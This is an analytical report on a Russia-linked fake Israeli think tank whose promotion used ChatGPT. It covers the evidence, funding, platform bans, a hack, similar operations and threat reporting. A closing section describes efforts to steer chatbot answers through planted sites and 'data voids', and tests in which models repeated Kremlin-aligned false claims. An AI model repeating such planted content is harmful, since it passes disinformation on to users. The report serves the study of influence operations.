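Such people could have believed in the project. Many Israelis distrust the European Union or think that small countries should depend less on Washington, and a new institute that offered them a title and a platform might have seemed like a good opportunity. They could also have done paid work for it without knowing where the money came from, or they could have known everything. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is true of any particular person.

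There are precedents for not telling participants who is behind an operation. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a plan to deface a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris and make Ukrainian nationalists look responsible. The people who carried it out were to believe that they were working for a Ukrainian charity. In the same leak, a Russian official estimated a 90% chance of placing a retired American general's experts in major Israeli media, but the general told reporters that he had no formal relationship with any Russian entity. A person's appearance in such a plan, or in an institute's publicity, is therefore poor evidence of what they knew.

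Reporters from VSquare, Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim later investigated the institute's founders. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site iPress, they found links between the founders and a man whom the Estonian authorities had suspected of hostile intelligence activity, as well as connections between the institute and people around Russia's presidential administration. This is the most direct published evidence that the institute itself, and not only its promoters, had Russian ties, but it doesn't show who gave the instructions. The Estonian authorities only suspected the man, and the founders could have known him without working for him.

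### The institute's denial

In its reply to Le Monde, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" the newspaper's portrayal of it as a "real-fake Israeli think tank" and the implied link to foreign information operations. "Real-fake" probably translates the French *vrai-faux*, which describes something genuine in form but false in substance, such as a real passport issued in an invented name.

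The institute says it brings together researchers, journalists and authors from different countries and professional traditions. It says it chose Israel as a good place to question "prevailing international interpretations". It also argues that other people's use of its name does not prove coordination.

This defense is stronger than most of the coverage allowed. The institute was legally registered in the country where it said it was. Criticizing NATO and the EU is lawful, and many people who do it have no connection to Russia. OpenAI's report did not settle what relationship the institute had with the operators.

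Russian operations also promote material from organizations unconnected to them. Meta describes one network that ran ads for authentic Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative, and another that repeatedly promoted real news stories that suited its aims in Armenia. If the operators had only shared the institute's articles, that would not show that the institute worked with them, just as the ads do not show that Reuters worked with the people who bought them.

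But some of the ChatGPT text appeared on accounts in the institute's own name. Reuters could easily show that an ad buyer in Russia doesn't run Reuters' accounts. The institute could likewise have listed its official accounts and said who managed them, but The Jerusalem Post and Brandt report no such explanation.

The institute's reason for choosing Israel is weak evidence for or against a Russian origin. Any think tank might praise its home country as a place for free inquiry, and someone hiding a Russian origin would also have wanted an address outside Russia.

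The unsigned statement did not respond to UNICEF's denial, but its most serious omission was the name of a leader. A director could have answered much of the suspicion by giving an interview and explaining how the institute began, who funded it and who chose the articles. There can be innocent reasons for staying anonymous, such as fear of harassment after being called a Russian front. That fear would explain why no leader came forward after August 25, but the website had not named one before then either.

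The statement came out a day before Meta published its findings, so it could not have addressed the invented analysts or fictitious authors.

### The leaked Social Design Agency documents

Suspicion about the SDA rests mainly on leaked documents. Šlerka summarized them for investigace.cz, writing that the company was planning influence operations by 2024. His summary shows what kind of business the SDA is in but doesn't connect it with the Burke Institute.

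The closest published match is a proposal described in *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026), written for Shomrim in May, three months before OpenAI's report. In the leaked correspondence, the SDA recognized that its propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source" that journalists could quote. It therefore proposed that Israelis with degrees in politics, sociology, economics and philosophy set up and run a research institute in Israel.

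| | Proposal in the leak | International Burke Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Rented offices in Haifa | Mailing address in Tel Aviv |
| Legal status | Registration planned | Registered nonprofit since July 2025 |
| People | Three Israeli founders on salaries | No founder or leader named on the website |
| Output | Dozens of papers, studies and videos a month | Copied articles, country reports and an index |

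The resemblance is striking, but some of it would apply to any new think tank, which needs an address, a registration and a few staff. It is more unusual for a Russian company to want an Israeli institute. However, the city is different, and Blau's description doesn't include a sovereignty index, which became the Burke Institute's main product, though an index could have been added later.

Blau did not name the Burke Institute and wrote that nothing in the documents indicated that the planned institute was ever established. The Burke Institute had been publishing for months by then. Either nobody had yet connected it to the planned institute, or the documents contained nothing that linked the two.

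The later investigation that iPress summarized, in which Shomrim took part, presents leaked figures as the budget for launching the Burke Institute: about $80,000 for the first six months and about 3 million rubles a month for content, work with opinion leaders and accommodation. Blau gives the same monthly sum but puts the first six months at 8.8 million rubles, or around $125,000.

The 8.8 million rubles and the $80,000 may well be the same budget, since they match at about 110 rubles to the dollar, roughly the rate in late November 2024. Blau's conversion uses a rate of about 70. If the difference is only the exchange rate, the document could date from shortly before somebody registered ibi.institute in February 2025, though this is a guess from two rounded numbers.

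*Projects 2026*, the leaked list of SDA plans, begins with a think tank, but it appears to be a different one from the Burke Institute. The translated file does not name the Burke Institute. Laine and colleagues report that a screenshot in the leak shows another site, the World Center for Strategic Studies, which was registered on March 30, 2026, more than a year after ibi.institute. Its analyses had no named authors, whereas the Burke Institute listed hundreds of experts.

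The SDA's plan for that site resembles the Burke Institute. The SDA wanted 50 publications a month that reworked or summarized reports from respected think tanks on topics "favorable to us", plus six original publications and two original reports. A company that planned one fake think tank in 2026 could have built another in 2025. But the similarity doesn't show that the SDA was behind the institute, because other Russian groups have used the same method. ANO Dialog had a fictitious research institute in Moldova, and Meta found invented opinion research pages in the network with suspected ties to the Internet Research Agency.

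Meta's report is the best reason to doubt that the SDA was behind the Burke network. Meta has tracked the SDA since 2022, and its report has a section on Doppelganger that describes the company's recent campaigns, including how they redirected users through a chain of web addresses and showed content only in certain countries. The report covers the Burke network later in the same chapter, under other case studies, and doesn't link it to the SDA. Meta knows the SDA's methods well and would probably have named the company if it had recognized them. But Meta had only 24 accounts and Pages to examine, and a new team or subcontractor might have worked differently.

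The Burke network only partly matches the SDA's known priorities. According to JISS, officials chosen by the Kremlin told the people behind Doppelganger in June 2024 to focus on France and Germany and "not to touch Israel and Turkey". The Burke network's main target was France, and its largest known Telegram channel was in German, but at least one of its other channels covered Türkiye. An Israeli address doesn't necessarily conflict with that instruction, since an institute can be based in Israel without trying to influence Israelis. The instruction may also have changed in the next two years.

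Together, the documents make the SDA the leading suspect. The case is stronger than when Šlerka wrote in early October, because reporters have since connected the budget and the founders with the institute. It would be stronger still if they published a page from the leak containing the institute's name or domain.

### Who paid

Less is known about who provided the money. Meta found $6,400 in ad spending, an amount a private enthusiast could afford, and the source cannot be identified from the currencies used. One journalist who spread the institute's material admitted receiving cash and later tried to withdraw the admission. Cash is hard to trace, and the person who hands it over may be several steps removed from its source.

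The leaked budget is much larger, at 26.8 million rubles (about $380,000 at Blau's exchange rate) for start-up costs and six months of content and promotion. Few volunteers could raise that much. But the budget was a request for money, and the SDA had a reason to ask for a lot. JISS notes that the company's people work for payment and have tried to convince their Kremlin sponsors that their campaigns succeed, even counting critical press coverage as an achievement.

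If the SDA did build the institute, the Russian presidential administration would be the most likely source of the money. An FBI agent said in a 2024 affidavit that the company was under the administration's "direction and control", and in the leaked chats an administration official appears to oversee funding. Laine and colleagues caution that many of the files have no clear author, so a plan could have come from the company, the administration or somebody else. Neither the company nor the administration replied to their questions. The SDA has also had commercial clients, including the oil company Gazprom Neft, so its involvement would not by itself prove that the state paid for the institute.

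The lead that Der Spiegel reported would suggest the Foreign Ministry instead. Both could be true, because JISS describes Russian information warfare as decentralized, with ministries, intelligence services, contractors and individuals mostly acting without precise orders from above. The institute could have had more than one sponsor, or a founder who pitched the idea to several. Its donation page listed an Israeli bank account, and the bank would have to know who controlled it. Israeli investigators could request those records, but OpenAI and newspapers can't.

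## How it was found, what was done, and how it compares

According to OpenAI, its inquiry began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the institute, which led investigators to the institute's website. The company did not explain how it noticed the posts. Its investigators may have spotted suspicious ChatGPT accounts and then searched the web for text those accounts had produced, which only OpenAI could have done. Or they may have seen the posts first and then looked for the users who had generated them. In that case, an outsider could have started the same inquiry after noticing that many apparently unconnected people were recommending an obscure think tank.

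OpenAI was examining the website by July 17 and published its report 39 days later. The company did not mention sharing information with others, but Meta wrote that it found the network on its own platforms "after reviewing information shared with us by our peers at OpenAI". Meta published two days after OpenAI, too little time to trace a network, remove it and write it up, so OpenAI almost certainly shared the information before publishing its report.

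Neither company has described that information. Links to a few Facebook posts would have been enough for Meta to start looking for other accounts that used the same device, phone number or payment card. That may be how Meta found the invented commentators on Instagram, where OpenAI had not reported any text written by ChatGPT.

Tips have also gone in the other direction. OpenAI began its 2024 investigation of "Stop News", a Russian operation that ran fake news websites, after reviewing clues in one of Meta's threat reports. An AI company can see a user ask for a post but often can't see who publishes it. A social media company has the opposite problem, so each can find accounts the other would miss.

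### What the bans left online

The operators lost their ChatGPT accounts and a small following on Facebook and Instagram in the bans, but neither OpenAI nor Meta controls the website. Fortune (2026) noted that it was still online two days after OpenAI's report, and Brandt found it publishing new material about a week after the report.

The domain registrar, which rents out the address, or the hosting company, which stores the pages, could have taken the site down. Both kinds of company usually act on malware, fraud or a court order and are reluctant to judge whether a think tank is genuine. The site was working at the same address in November, so the registrar had not permanently suspended it.

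OpenAI found the operation's posts on X, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram as well as Facebook. Neither OpenAI nor Meta mentions whether the other companies removed anything or whether any government acted. OpenAI may have warned those companies privately, as it did Meta. In the Stop News case, it wrote that it had shared technical clues with "the relevant authorities and distribution platforms", but its report on the institute contains no such statement. The institute's main Telegram channel was posting regularly in November, so Telegram had not banned it.

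Meta writes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Doppelganger, for example, disappeared from Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and came back in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary. The institute's promoters would find it easier to return, because their website survived and they would need only new social media accounts and another chatbot.

### The hack and the institute's return

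The parody that appeared in October briefly did what neither company could. *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026), from the Cyfluence Research Center (CRC), which studies online influence campaigns, attributes it to an anonymous group called Rotten Reliable News (RRN). RRN claimed responsibility on X on October 23. It had also taken over the institute's main Telegram channel. The group runs rrn.world, which once belonged to Doppelganger and which RRN says it took from the Social Design Agency (SDA). Nobody has established who RRN's members are or whether a government supports them.

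By November 2 the institute had restored its website and was publishing again, and it had recovered the Telegram channel too.

RRN said that breaking in was easy because the site let an ordinary user create an administrator account. It called the institute's platform a "dirty vibe coded site", meaning that somebody had let an AI tool write the software without checking it properly. If this is true, AI helped to build the website as well as promote it. But RRN is not a neutral source, and human programmers also make mistakes like the one with administrator accounts.

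The hack also led a named leader of the institute to come forward for the first time. In a statement dated October 29, Roy Jankelowitz, the institute's newly appointed director, called the break-in a crime under Israeli law and said the authorities knew about it. Reporters can now put questions to him, though he is new to the job and may not be able to explain who founded the institute or chose its articles.

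The hack had an advantage over a complaint to a registrar because it took effect within hours of the publication of several investigations into the institute, when curious readers were most likely to visit. But the institute recovered in less than two weeks and could now present itself as the victim of a crime. CRC also notes that independent hackers may disrupt a target before investigators have collected evidence from it.

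Israeli regulators have slower but more lasting options. RRN's reply to Jankelowitz cited Israel's rules on foreign funding, which require nonprofits to disclose donations from foreign governments. If the institute received such money and didn't declare it, the authorities could act without judging whether its views were acceptable. They would first have to show that the money came from a foreign government, which nobody has done publicly.

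### Earlier Russian operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's claim that it had never seen a Russia-linked operation go to "such elaborate lengths" covers only operations that OpenAI had disrupted. Three of them are similar enough to the Burke case to be worth comparing.

Stop News used ChatGPT to generate comments, images and the articles on its own websites. "Helgoland Bite", which OpenAI described in 2025, produced short articles and comments in German. "Fish Food" was a content farm linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blog. According to The Insider, some of Fish Food's ChatGPT text appeared on Rybar's accounts and website, while accounts with no clear link to Rybar posted comments in English.

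| Operation | What AI made | Main disguise | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News (2024) | Articles in English and French, comments, cartoon-style images | Websites posing as British and African news outlets | Fewer than 100 followers for most accounts found on X; Category Three |
| Helgoland Bite (2025) | German articles and comments, a profile picture | A Telegram channel posing as independent local news | 1,755 subscribers on Telegram, over 27,000 followers on X; upper Category Two |
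| Fish Food (February 2026) | Posts in several languages, promotional videos, business proposals | Comments from accounts with no visible link to Rybar | Over 150,000 views for one post, very few for another |
| Burke Institute (August 2026) | Promotional posts, replies, channel logos | A research institute with an index and a list of experts | Lower Category Three |

The institute had the most developed disguise of the four. Besides the name and supply of articles that any fake news site needs, it had a research method, country scores and hundreds of author pages. Most of the work on this disguise did not involve ChatGPT, whereas in Stop News, ChatGPT supplied much of what visitors to the websites read.

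Stop News was better than the Burke Institute at finding partners. The Burke Institute listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The people behind Stop News persuaded a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California to announce "information partnerships" on their own websites. A reader who checked with the school would have found that the partnership was real. OpenAI could not tell how the operators had arranged these deals or what they wanted from them.

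OpenAI had also banned accounts belonging to Doppelganger, which made many copies of news websites and used chains of redirecting addresses. That probably took more technical work than one think tank. OpenAI's claim is fair if "elaborate" refers to the care put into a single false institution, but doubtful if it refers to the size of the whole operation. It is also unclear whose effort OpenAI was measuring. If people in Israel built the institute and users in Russia only advertised it, the people with the ChatGPT accounts did not do most of the elaborate work.

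The elaborate disguise doesn't seem to have attracted many readers. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes two Fish Food posts that came from a single prompt, one of which passed 150,000 views while the other was almost ignored. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes such differences mainly to the popularity of the posting accounts. Unlike Rybar, the institute had to find an audience, and its scholarly appearance was better suited to winning a few influential citations than many followers.

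Some of the earlier cases contained better clues about money. The Helgoland Bite users asked ChatGPT how to contact German opposition activists and bloggers. They also had it translate messages from Russian into German, some of which mentioned payments or agreed times for posting. Fish Food's users drafted proposals for influence work in Africa, including on elections, with budgets of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI reported nothing similar from the accounts that promoted the institute. Their operators may have discussed money elsewhere, or OpenAI may have chosen not to publish what it found.

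### Other research fronts

Six weeks after its report on the institute, OpenAI described a Russian operation with a front at least as elaborate. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives ran a body called the Social Research Center in Latin America. It claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora and India's relations with countries there. The operatives recruited local people to do research for it, and these recruits apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

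The Burke Institute's copied articles were easy to expose with a web search. Much of the Latin American center's output was original work by its own employees, so a search would have found no earlier version. An employee who answered a reporter's questions honestly would even have helped the deception. But the center cost more to run because it needed people to do the research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators apparently controlled the center through an invented person named Mia Clark. They used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. This makes it more plausible that the Burke operator who kept asking for Russian summaries of Telegram channels was also reporting to someone.

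OpenAI placed the Latin American operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the first time it had disrupted one at that level. The research center was probably not the only reason for the rating, since the operators also produced fake leaked documents and claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories. A forged document about a minister, if people believe it, is more likely to make the news than a sovereignty score.

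The fictitious institute that Meta found in Moldova, "vocepentru / rvm", was a cover for opinion polls. GLOBSEC, a Slovakia-based think tank, had drawn attention to it before Meta's report. The wider network, which ANO Dialog helped to run, had about 8,000 followers on its Facebook Pages. Operators can learn something about their audience from poll answers, which they can't do with an index. While promoting articles about the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev, the same campaign asked Americans whether they viewed him positively.

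The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, the fake American think tank created for the Israeli government, was much less secret about its sponsor. Israelinfo, citing The Guardian, writes that the institute had no address or staff but had recently registered with the US Justice Department as a lobbyist for Israel. The Burke Institute is also in a public register, as an Israeli nonprofit, but its entry doesn't reveal a foreign sponsor.

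Registration makes the Hanover Institute easier to investigate, but it does not make it an honest research institute, and few people check a government register before reading a think tank's report. It is still reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because the Hanover Institute's sponsor has publicly accepted responsibility and the International Burke Institute's sponsor, if it has one, has not.

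The fronts also differ in how firmly investigators have identified who ran them. Meta named the organizations behind the Moldovan polls. OpenAI traced the Latin American center to Russia but not to a particular employer. OpenAI and Meta likewise traced the Burke Institute to Russia without identifying an employer.

### The case for regular threat reports

Brandt argues that AI companies should publish reports on such operations regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss. Regular reports would create a public record of foreign influence activity, give journalists and researchers leads to follow, and let other companies act against the same people. Officials could use the reports to deal with current campaigns and prepare for later ones.

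The Burke case supports much of this. Shomrim's article on the leaked plan for an Israeli research institute had not named the Burke Institute. OpenAI's report gave reporters a name and a web address, and by late October several newsrooms had linked the institute to the plan. Meta also removed a network that it found through OpenAI's information, but OpenAI had shared that information privately, so the removal did not depend on a published report.

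OpenAI had been publishing such cases since 2024, and in 2026 it did so at least in February, August and October. To follow Brandt's proposal, companies that publish little or nothing would therefore have to change the most, and all companies would have to report regularly instead of choosing when to publish.

Even with a routine, a company would still choose what to include, which is the main weakness of these reports. It could leave out an operation that embarrassed it or involved an important customer, and readers could not tell from the published list. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Meta did so here, and Meta's report covers a network from Ukraine and an Israeli influence-for-hire business as well as Russian and Iranian operations.

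The reports also cover only people who used a company's service and got caught. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer sends no prompts to any AI company, so they could have generated every promotional post in this case without OpenAI being able to notice. If detection makes more operators switch to such models, the number of published cases could fall while operations increase.

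Outsiders can't check the account data, and some of this secrecy is justified, since a full release would expose innocent users. But OpenAI could still have listed the 36 articles it sampled, or given the number of banned accounts, which would have shown whether a few people or dozens were involved. Its report on Stop News listed four web addresses the operation used, and Meta publishes its technical clues on the software site GitHub.

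Publicity can also help a small operation. The institute's posts typically had very few views before newspapers in several countries wrote about it. OpenAI was still right to publish, because the listed experts could not object to something they had never heard of. A short report that makes clear how few people an operation reached is less likely to exaggerate its importance than a dramatic one.

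### Whether such sites aim to be quoted by chatbots

Some research fronts are clearly made for chatbots to read. Wullman (2026) writes in *124 reports in nine days* that the Hanover Institute used technology designed to get its material into the answers of ChatGPT and other AI tools. According to Israelinfo, the institute's 124 reports came to 560,000 words, or about 4,500 each. Software can read that much in nine days, but hardly anyone would. The company that runs the site's platform promises clients that AI models will cite their content.

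In a Hebrew article published the same day, Wullman reported that officials admitted the millions spent on influencing chatbots had produced little. +972 Magazine's *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026) also describes heavy Israeli spending on such efforts.

A website can influence a chatbot if its pages are included in the model's training data or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web for an answer. Meta says it filters material from known influence operations out of its training data. This can't help with a site that nobody has identified yet, and it doesn't stop a chatbot from finding the excluded pages through a search.

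*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on "data voids", subjects where a chatbot can find little except Kremlin-aligned websites. Each model gave 128 answers on contested topics. About 70% of Claude's answers and 71% of Mistral's repeated contested or false claims from those sites, often without rebutting them. These figures do not apply to chatbot answers in general, because GDI looked for subjects with poor coverage. GDI suggests that a list of sites to exclude could solve the problem, but it has an interest in that solution because it compiles such lists for advertisers.

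The Burke Sovereignty Index fits the description of a data void quite well. Before August 2026, almost everything written about it came from the institute or people promoting it. A chatbot that searched for the index would probably have found little criticism. It could also easily have used the site's country reports and exact scores to answer a question about how independent Portugal or Russia is.

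But nobody has published evidence that a chatbot quoted the institute, or that its operators were trying to make one do so. OpenAI reported no requests about search engines or chatbots from the banned accounts. The institute also published much less than the Hanover Institute, and much more slowly, and its scholars' names and photographs seem intended to impress human readers. CRC mentions AI summaries that would have led readers to the parody while it was online, but gives no example.

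Anyone can test whether chatbots now use the institute as a source by asking several of them which countries are the most sovereign and checking their citations. This wouldn't show how the same chatbots answered before August. There has been more news coverage since then, so a chatbot asked about the index by name should now find what OpenAI reported along with the rankings. A question that doesn't mention the index is a harder test, because the chatbot could take a score from the institute's website without looking up who published it.
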